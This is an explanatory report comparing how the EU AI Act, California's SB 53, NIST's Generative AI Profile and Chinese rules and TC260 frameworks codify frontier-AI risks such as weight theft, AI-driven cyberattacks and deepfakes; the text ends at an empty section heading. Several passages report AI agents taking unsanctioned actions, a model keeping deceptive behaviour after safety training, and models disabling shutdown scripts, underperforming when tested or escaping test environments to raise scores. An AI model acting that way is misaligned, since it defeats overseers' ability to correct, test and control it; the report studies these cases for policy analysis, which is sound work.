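# Which governments and bodies have written frontier-AI risks into rules, and how their clauses compare with the volume of AI legislation

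## What it means to write an AI risk into rules

Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and participants in international meetings have written the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into laws, guidance and pledges. The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024. California followed in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a statute on the largest AI models. At a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, states have issued declarations and companies have made promises.

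Most frontier-AI risk management remains voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report found that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into legal requirements.

A summit declaration and a statute can both address the theft of AI models, but only the statute can let a regulator fine a company that leaves its models unguarded. Comparing such texts requires some technical vocabulary, knowledge of which documents bind whom, and a scale for grading what each clause does.

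### Frontier AI, model weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that there is no settled definition of the term. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, define it relatively, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Governments have tended to define it by an amount of computing power instead. A relative definition stays current as the technology improves, but a company about to train a model cannot be sure whether the result will fall under it.

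Model weights are the numbers that store what a model learns in training. California's SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Weights that developers keep secret are therefore worth stealing, though some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

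An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It can create files, act on the web or hand parts of the work to other agents, so it can cause harm through what it does as well as what it tells people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite these events in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* as a reason to ask whether the law should place duties on the models themselves.

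### Why the thresholds count computing power

Training compute is the total number of calculations, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. A training-compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies. The two thresholds that recur are the EU's 10^25 FLOP, above which a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (*Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk), and California's, which is ten times higher at 10^26 FLOP.

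The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom sustain their rated speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3.

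Compute tracks danger only roughly, and it appeals to legislators largely for practical reasons. Larger training runs tend to yield more capable models. Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer can calculate the figure cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and that the firm renting out the computers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because large training runs are expensive, a threshold also spares small companies from the rules.

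Legislators give similar reasons. The AI Act's preamble treats compute as one of several approximations of what a model can do (*Recital 111*, AI Act Service Desk). It adds that developers can foresee crossing the compute threshold because they allocate computing resources in advance (*Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and favor ones that companies can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. According to a statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, companies above 10^26 FLOP spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

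The measure is getting worse. Two other uses of computing power have grown in importance, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026): reinforcement learning, a kind of training done after the initial run, and "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while it answers. The EU and California both count later training towards their totals, but not test-time compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against counting later training, partly because fine-tuning (further training on extra data) usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as the initial run.

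Outsiders also find it harder to check a model's training compute than the theory suggests. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it could not rule out another 22, often because the developers had published too little. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. EU and Californian law both provide for revising their thresholds.

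### Three risks to compare

Three risks serve as test cases, because they involve different culprits and different points at which a rule could intervene.

- Weight theft: an intruder, a spy or an employee copies a developer's secret weights. The thief gains the product of a very expensive training run and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model without them.
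- Cyberattacks carried out by AI: an AI system finds weaknesses in computer networks and breaks into them, under a hacker's direction or largely on its own. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations, Bengio and colleagues report.
- Synthetic media in elections: someone uses AI to make or alter images, sound, video or text in order to mislead voters. Where the result passes for a real person or event, such as a candidate giving a speech that never took place, it is a deepfake.

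### Kinds of instrument and stages of a rule

"Instrument" is the general word for any document that sets or proposes rules or commitments. Six kinds matter here.

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | California's SB 53 |
| Regulation | A government or agency, using powers from a statute | Everyone within its scope | South Korea's 2026 Enforcement Decree on AI |
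| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | European harmonised standards |
| Voluntary guidance | Usually a public agency | Nobody | The Generative AI Profile of the US standards agency NIST |
| Declaration | Governments at a meeting | Nobody in law | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| Company pledge | One or more companies | Its makers, as a matter of reputation | The Seoul commitments of 2024 |

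The AI Act is formally an EU "regulation", but it is primary legislation and belongs with the statutes. Treaties also bind the states that join them, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one binding text among the international instruments on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. Schwab and colleagues found that the convention contains no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models.

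Non-binding documents can shape binding rules. The AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles are not law. Brookings, an American research institute, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. Standards can also gain legal force, because a company that follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the law. As of July 2026, no such standard existed for general-purpose models, so the EU's detailed code of practice for them bound only the companies that had signed it.

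Someone proposes a rule, a legislature or other authority enacts it, and it later comes into force, meaning people must obey it. SB 53 was proposed on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the article with the 10^25 threshold took effect only on 2 August 2025, according to the *Article 51* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, another online edition of the Act.

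Many proposals never get that far. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would require AI providers to assess large-scale risks, but none of the four had passed as of 30 July 2026. Counting bills together with laws would therefore include duties that no company has to meet.

### Four levels of codification

Codification here means writing a risk into an instrument. It has four levels: naming the risk, defining it, tying it to a duty, and tying it to an enforceable duty.

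- Named: "Frontier AI raises new concerns, among them the theft of model weights."
- Defined: "Frontier AI raises new concerns, among them the theft of model weights, meaning any copying of a model's weights by a person whom the developer has not authorised."
- Tied to a duty: "A developer of frontier AI shall protect its models against the theft of model weights, meaning any copying of a model's weights by a person whom the developer has not authorised."
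- Tied to an enforceable duty: the same sentence, followed by "The AI Commissioner shall inspect this protection every year and may fine a developer that fails to provide it up to 2 per cent of its annual turnover."

The definition makes clear what the rule covers, which includes an employee who copies the weights without permission but not a developer that publishes its own weights. The word "shall" then imposes a duty on a particular party. The last version names an official who can check whether the developer has complied, and sets a penalty if it has not.

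Guidance that recommends a measure ("developers should encrypt their weights") counts as naming or defining the risk, because it creates no duty, however detailed it is. A company that promises to guard its weights takes on a duty, but that duty is enforceable only if a regulator or court can hold the company to it. A bill gets the level its wording would have as law, plus the label "proposed".

Texts sometimes skip a level. Of the 20 binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined, 15 impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI or any equivalent class of model. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategy papers, where they have little effect. A clause therefore counts at the highest level it reaches, even if it skips a lower one. Naming a supervisor does not show that a rule can be enforced, since almost every body in their sample that is tasked with evaluating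 AI lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### Three ways of counting

"Who has codified this risk?" can mean three different things, each with a different answer. Suppose country A has thirty bills and resolutions that each mention the theft of model weights once, country B has a single voluntary handbook with forty clauses on it, and country C has one statute with one clause on it, backed by an inspector and a fine. Country A has the most documents, B has the most clauses, and only C has an enforceable duty.

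Schwab and colleagues mapped 101 instruments in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty have at least one provision on assessing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI, but only four have put any such provision into binding law. Only the EU and South Korea have a binding, economy-wide duty on model providers in force. Britain has ten provisions that assign the assessment to public authorities, about a third of all such provisions in the sample, but none of the ten is binding law.

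Each count also depends on the unit chosen. Schwab and colleagues counted each section of a text as one record, which gives South Korea five binding provisions on risk assessment and the EU one. They warn that such numbers show where the text is dense and give little indication of how strong the obligations are. The same duties may count once if they are in one long article, but five times if a law spreads them over five short sections.

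Documents vary even more. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 American federal texts, both proposed and enacted. One is a section of a flood-forecasting act that creates a research fellowship and lists AI as a possible topic. In a count of documents, that section has the same weight as an entire statute on frontier models.

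All three counts can also miss laws that don't mention AI, because collections of AI legislation usually leave out general statutes. In many countries, for example, breaking into a company's servers and copying its model weights is already a crime under ordinary computer-misuse law.

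## NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary catalogue of risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies. In July 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), a guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text, images, sound and video.

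The profile supplements the AI Risk Management Framework, a general handbook that NIST released in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that build or use AI. A "profile" applies the framework's advice to one setting or technology. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST write a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST issued a draft in April 2024 and the final text on 26 July.

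A public working group advised NIST on governance, testing before release, incident reporting, and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and who has changed it). NIST says its suggested actions mainly address these four topics.

### Twelve risks

NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
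| Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and related damage to ecosystems |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI, unjustified aversion to it, or emotional entanglement |
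| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Cyberattacks that use AI, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted data, models and software from other suppliers |

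The information security category covers both attacks on a model, such as theft of its weights, and cyberattacks that use AI. Political deepfakes fall under information integrity, and sexual deepfakes fall mainly under obscene content.

### From a risk to a numbered action

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibility. Map covers working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding what to do with the results. NIST attaches its suggested actions to numbered subcategories within each function. The code GV-1.3-003, for example, marks the third action under subcategory 1.3 of Govern. The profile contains 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

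Offensive cyber capability shows how the parts connect. NIST first defines the risk as lower barriers to such capabilities, including through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A longer description cites reports that language models could already find some weaknesses in systems and write code to exploit them. It adds that skilled attackers might build AI assistants to help them avoid detection and gain wider access once inside a network. Actions under all four functions then take up the risk:

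- GV-1.3-003: before developing a highly capable model, prepare a plan to test it periodically for offensive cyber capabilities, and a policy for responding to the results.
- MP-4.1-005: consider offensive cyber capabilities when setting rules for collecting and keeping data.
- MS-2.7-007: use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately probe a system for flaws, to see whether people could use the model to attack other systems.
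- MG-4.1-002: keep monitoring the system for cyber risks after release.

Another action, GV-1.3-007, recommends a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST lets each organisation decide what is unacceptable. A company could therefore run the tests, find that its model is good at hacking, judge the risk tolerable and release the model without departing from the profile.

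### The wording on weights, cyberattacks and deepfakes

The profile has very little on weight theft. Its definition of information security mentions attacks that may compromise the confidentiality or integrity of model weights. Only one of the 212 actions, MS-2.7-001, names "model theft or exposure of model weights", in a list of threats that also includes backdoors, data breaches and eavesdropping. NIST suggests applying "established security measures" to assess how likely and how serious these threats are. It does not specify how strong the protection should be, or whether to plan for a spy agency or an ordinary criminal. Two other actions cover model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs all or part of a model, typically by studying its answers.

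The profile gives synthetic media much more space. NIST separates misinformation, which people produce or spread without meaning to deceive, from disinformation, which they spread deliberately. It describes deepfakes as highly realistic synthetic audiovisual content and photorealistic images, and cites a synthetic picture of a Pentagon explosion that spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. Action MP-5.1-002 recommends identifying harms such as disinformation and deepfakes, ranking them by likelihood and impact, and judging how well provenance tools address them. MS-2.7-005 recommends measuring how often watermarks and similar tools give false alarms or miss synthetic content.

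None of the risk descriptions or actions mentions elections. The closest is action GV-1.3-006, which is to reconsider how much risk an organisation accepts in light of factors including "impacts on democratic processes".

| Risk | Most specific action | Level of codification |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | MS-2.7-001 | Named |
| Cyberattacks carried out by AI | GV-1.3-003 | Defined |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | MP-5.1-002 | Defined, but without reference to elections |

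As guidance, the profile ties none of the three to a duty.

A count of clauses would give a misleading picture of NIST's priorities. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, and about a third of the actions carry the information integrity tag, while about a quarter carry the information security tag. This does not mean that NIST worried most about disinformation, because well over half of the information integrity actions deal with provenance or the tracing of content, one of the working group's four topics. Many of them would apply equally to a company checking the source of its marketing images.

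### Only risks with existing evidence

NIST limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It excluded speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems, though it allowed for future updates to add them.

The profile's main omission is loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot readily stop. Executive Order 14110 had defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a powerful general-purpose model with potential for serious harm, including models that could evade human control through deception. The profile quotes the opening of that definition, about training data and size, but leaves out the part about dangers.

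NIST's public draft of April 2024 listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under human-AI configuration. It also described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give deceptive outputs, and the model kept giving them after the researchers tried to correct it with standard safety techniques. The final definition of the category omits misalignment and deception. The draft's matching passage on uncertain risks does not include the evidence rule that appears in the final version.

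There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because companies have limited time for voluntary guidance and are more likely to act on problems that have already occurred. But NIST applied it unevenly. It kept weapons information on the list while reporting that, in recent studies, language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine with creating biological threats and planning attacks. Its own draft contained experimental evidence of deception. China's voluntary AI safety framework, published in September 2024, included the possibility of AI escaping human control.

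The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published version 1.1 of its risk-management profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models in January 2025. The Berkeley profile uses the same four functions as NIST's, so a company can work through the two together. It is written mainly for developers of the largest models, and it extends NIST's list towards severe and catastrophic outcomes. Under Map, developers are to consider whether a model could manipulate or deceive people or escape their understanding and control, and to set limits in advance on the risks they will accept. Under Measure, the Berkeley researchers recommend tracking important risks even when nobody can yet measure them. Their profile is voluntary, like NIST's, but lacks the standing of a government document.

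In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases of unsanctioned action by AI agents, which is the kind of evidence needed under NIST's rule. In October 2026 NIST addressed the danger in a separate document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Its ten voluntary practices include shutting down the unwanted activity, strengthening containment before restarting the agents, and notifying the government.

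### After the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction that had produced the profile but did not withdraw the profile. A copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) web page from that month describes the profile as partly a response to the order. By mid-2026 the page no longer mentioned the order, but it still offered the profile and said the underlying framework was being revised.

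The White House set the direction of that revision in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The instruction does not name the profile, but the effects would be substantial if NIST extended it there, because misinformation is part of the profile's definition of information integrity, and bias and environmental impacts are whole categories of risk.

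The same plan calls for NIST to do more about deepfakes. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described plans to turn a deepfake evaluation program into guidance and a benchmark for forensic examiners, with results reliable enough for court. The administration thus wanted less attention to misinformation as a general risk and better tools for testing whether a particular recording is genuine.

In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". By the end of September it had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*.

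### The unfinished guidance on misuse

Executive Order 14110 also led to guidance specifically for developers of powerful models. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published the first draft, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. It covers deliberate misuse, including weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) goes well beyond the Generative AI Profile on weight theft, making management of that risk one of its seven objectives. It recommends that developers estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it, decide how much misuse risk they will accept, and set security goals with a timeline for meeting them. The order matters because weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, which may be before anyone has tested the finished model.

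The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) changed the objective to protecting the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". The institute also added an appendix on cyber misuse, as well as advice for other businesses. Cloud companies, for instance, can use physical and digital security to protect the weights they host.

NIST's most detailed advice on weight theft, AI 800-1, appears never to have left the draft stage, though sources disagree. An August 2025 update to Werner's *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI* (2024) reported that NIST had finalised the guidance in mid-2025. A later update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes it as a draft guide that was still active in August 2025. The official record supports the second account. NIST's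 *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announces only a second draft, with comments due by 15 March 2025, and NIST's March 2026 list of guidelines includes AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not AI 800-1. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert also records no step after the consultation closed.

### Agents and monitoring in 2026

NIST's newer work concentrates on testing, security and what happens after release. AI 800-2 is a draft on how to run automated evaluations, AI 800-3 covers the statistics behind them, and AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of deployed systems. NIST also asked the public how to secure AI agents and, according to its March briefing, received about 400 submissions. In February it began an initiative on standards for agents. In a keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for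 agents existed yet.

In the autumn, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin reported on a May meeting of more than 400 people and listed future work on monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents. NIST (2026) then published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December. Later in November, it sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do.

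This work addresses frontier risks more directly than the 2024 profile did, particularly cyberattacks and loss of control. It is no more binding than the profile, since the documents are drafts, reports or voluntary advice.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

A legislature can give guidance legal effect by referring to it in a statute, as Texas did in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot put right.

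The Texas act also gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through an internal review. Such a company can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. Although the profile is voluntary, records showing that a company followed it could therefore protect the company from a large fine.

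This kind of reference rewards compliance without requiring it, and it matters only for conduct that the statute already prohibits. The Texas act does not require developers to guard their weights, so the defence gives no direct legal force to the profile's line on model theft. Because the act refers to the "most recent version", NIST can change the content of the defence by revising the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

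Contracts can turn the profile's suggestions into obligations. NIST recommends contracts that set out security requirements and expectations about content provenance (GV-6.1-004). A hospital buying an AI system could require its supplier to carry out the security assessment in MS-2.7-001, and could sue for breach of contract if the supplier did not. But only the parties to the contract could normally sue, and a frontier developer selling a standard product to millions of customers has little reason to negotiate such terms with each of them.

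### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

Critics of voluntary guidance argue that it has the least effect on the companies that most need it. A careless developer can ignore the profile without penalty, and a careful one would probably test its models anyway. NIST does not require anyone to report which actions they have taken, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the profile has changed behaviour. NIST also softened the text during drafting. The April 2024 draft marked some groups of actions as "foundational" and described them as the minimum that organisations should do. NIST removed this minimum from the final version and changed "actions" to "suggested actions".

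Defenders of the profile can reply that guidance often develops into rules. NIST produced the profile within nine months of the executive order, faster than many legislatures could pass a statute on twelve risks. The profile gave companies, buyers and lawmakers a shared list of problems, which the Texas legislature could refer to instead of writing its own.

The reply is convincing where the guidance is specific enough for others to enforce. A court or customer can check whether a developer prepared a test plan for offensive cyber capabilities before it began building a model. It would be much harder to decide whether a developer had done enough to prevent the theft of model weights, because the profile only suggests assessing the threat and sets no standard of protection.

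## China's rules and guidance: binding on content, mostly advisory on frontier risks

China has binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public, and voluntary guidance on AI risks much like NIST's. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI, issues most of the binding rules, often jointly with other ministries. These rules mainly govern what AI systems produce. Most of the guidance comes from TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes standards for cybersecurity and AI. The guidance covers dangers that the binding rules barely address, including the theft of model weights and AI that escapes human control.

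### The 2023 rules for generative AI

In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. "Measures" are binding rules that government departments make under existing statutes. The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China.

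Providers must uphold "core socialist values". They must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or spreads false and harmful information. They also have duties on discrimination, intellectual property and personal data. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

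The Measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This gap matters for frontier risks because a model can be stolen or escape control before release. A developer could train a very powerful model for internal use, and the Measures would not require it to test the model or guard its weights.

### How a provider files

Any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. For a company launching a chatbot on its own model, the process runs roughly as follows:

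1. The company checks its training data and tests the chatbot. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, published in February 2024, lists 31 risks and sets pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.
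2. The company sends its assessment report to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the CAC in Beijing.
4. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch the chatbot. It must display the model's name and filing number.
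5. Within ten working days of launch, the company also files details of its algorithm in a separate national register.

A company that builds its service on another firm's filed model usually only has to register with the provincial office. Filing itself works much like a licence, because the CAC can withhold the filing number.

The first group of the 31 risks covers violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. No group deals specifically with weapons knowledge, hacking or loss of control.

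### Labels and deepfakes

China regulated deepfakes before it regulated chatbots. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, a service that edits faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of anyone they imitate. Providers must verify users' identities and label output that could mislead the public, such as a swapped face. Nobody may use these services to make or spread fake news.

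The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, set out a fuller system of visible and embedded labels. For an AI-generated video, it works like this:

1. The company whose tool generates the video puts a visible notice on its opening frames.
2. The company also embeds a label in the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see. This records that AI made the content, who provided the tool, and a reference number.
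3. A user who posts the video on a platform must declare that AI made it.
4. The platform checks the metadata. If it finds the embedded label, it marks the video as AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user has made a declaration, it marks the video as possibly AI-generated. Without either, it marks the video as suspected AI content if it detects other signs of generation.

App stores must check the labelling materials of apps that generate content. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. A user can ask for a file without the visible notice, but the provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement, and must keep records for at least six months.

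The CAC enforces these duties and imposed penalties for missing labels in April 2026. A screen recording or converted copy can lose its metadata, so the platform then has to rely on the user's honesty and its own detection software. A label also does not show whether the content is true.

None of these rules is specific to elections, and the labelling duty is the same for a fake politician as for a fake advertisement. But the bans on fake news and harmful false information let the authorities suppress a political deepfake even if it is labelled.

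### Companions and the Cybersecurity Law

In 2026 the CAC added measures on human-like interaction services, such as AI companions that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a person take over when a user expressed an intention to kill themselves. The final rules ban AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. The newsletter concludes that the government encourages companion services in principle but subjects them to defined requirements. The measures extend binding regulation beyond the content of answers to the effect of a long relationship on the user.

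The national legislature also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but it gives developers no new duties. AI Safety in China took it as a sign of continued policy attention.

An older part of the same law is more relevant to weight theft. It requires network operators to protect their networks against intrusion and data leaks. This general duty would cover a server that holds model weights, although the law does not mention weights.

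### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The latest, version 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an official notice on 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua.

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies (interview excerpted in China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

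TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into flaws in the technology and harms from its use, and proposes technical measures for each group. Version 2.0 added a third category for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, and five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). A regulator would grade an AI system by how it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate risk categories for AI agents and for "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines.

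| Risk | What the versions cover | Examples of proposed countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | 1.0: easier access to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. 2.0: terrorists obtaining such knowledge through AI that retrieves documents | Keep sensitive material out of training data; trace how customers use a system |
| Open-weight models | 1.0: flaws passing from one model to others built on it. 2.0: criminals training "malicious models". 3.0: removal of safeguards | Assess how flaws spread between models |
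| Loss of control | 1.0: AI seeking power over humans. 2.0: a principle that humans keep the final decision. 3.0: models that deceive testers or resist shutdown | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
| Cyberattacks | 1.0: automated hacking and phishing. 3.0: agents that attack without instructions to do so | Limit services and remove features that people could abuse |
| Theft of models | 1.0: theft of parameters and trade secrets. 3.0: theft of weights through flaws in computing facilities | Secure development standards; safer computing platforms |
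| Agents | 3.0: misuse of permissions, hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory | A separate risk management framework for agents |

The countermeasures often fall short of the risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the passage on weapons in version 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training involves dual-use knowledge. One remedy they quote is excluding sensitive data from training, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024. On its own, this does little to stop a model from retrieving sensitive documents that were not in its training data.

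Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the risks of these models are a delicate subject in China. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of those risks, but they found its countermeasure unsatisfying because TC260 only advised stronger assessment of how flaws spread. In version 3.0, TC260 identifies the harder problem that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot then repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules.

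Version 3.0 also lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reposted state television interview. The document has no penalties, so a regulator could punish such an act only if it also broke a binding rule.

The treatment of loss of control has changed most. In 2024, TC260 placed it last among the "ethical" risks and wrote of AI becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans. The measures under the same heading dealt with discrimination and with emergency controls in important sectors. Version 2.0 made trustworthy use and preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap", China Daily reported.

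Version 3.0 describes the risk largely in terms of observed behaviour. TC260 refers to reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. Unlike NIST, TC260 had included the risk in speculative terms in 2024 and added the evidence later.

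TC260's treatment of cyberattacks has changed in a similar way. The 2024 version covers people who use AI to crack passwords, write malicious code or send phishing emails. TC260 now adds agents that are given a legitimate task but independently plan and carry out an attack on a system. It also warns that defences based on fixed rules may fail against attackers whose AI adapts.

Model theft gets much less attention. The 2024 version treats it mainly as a loss of intellectual property and business secrets. The 2026 version lists stolen weights as a possible result of flaws in chips, computing networks and the platforms that distribute computing work. Neither passage covers what a thief could do with a powerful model, and the 2024 technical measures set no standard for protecting models against criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services.

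The 2024 version treats synthetic media partly as a national security issue. TC260 warns that fake news, images, audio and video can be used for "cognitive warfare" and to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and it recommends research into detection. On the four-level scale, the framework names model theft and defines autonomous cyberattacks, but attaches no duty to either. Only synthetic media reaches the level of an enforceable duty, through the labelling Measures.

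In the 2024 version, TC260 proposed registering AI systems above a certain level of "computing and reasoning capacities". This resembles the compute thresholds of the EU and California, but TC260 gave no figure.

### Agents after OpenClaw

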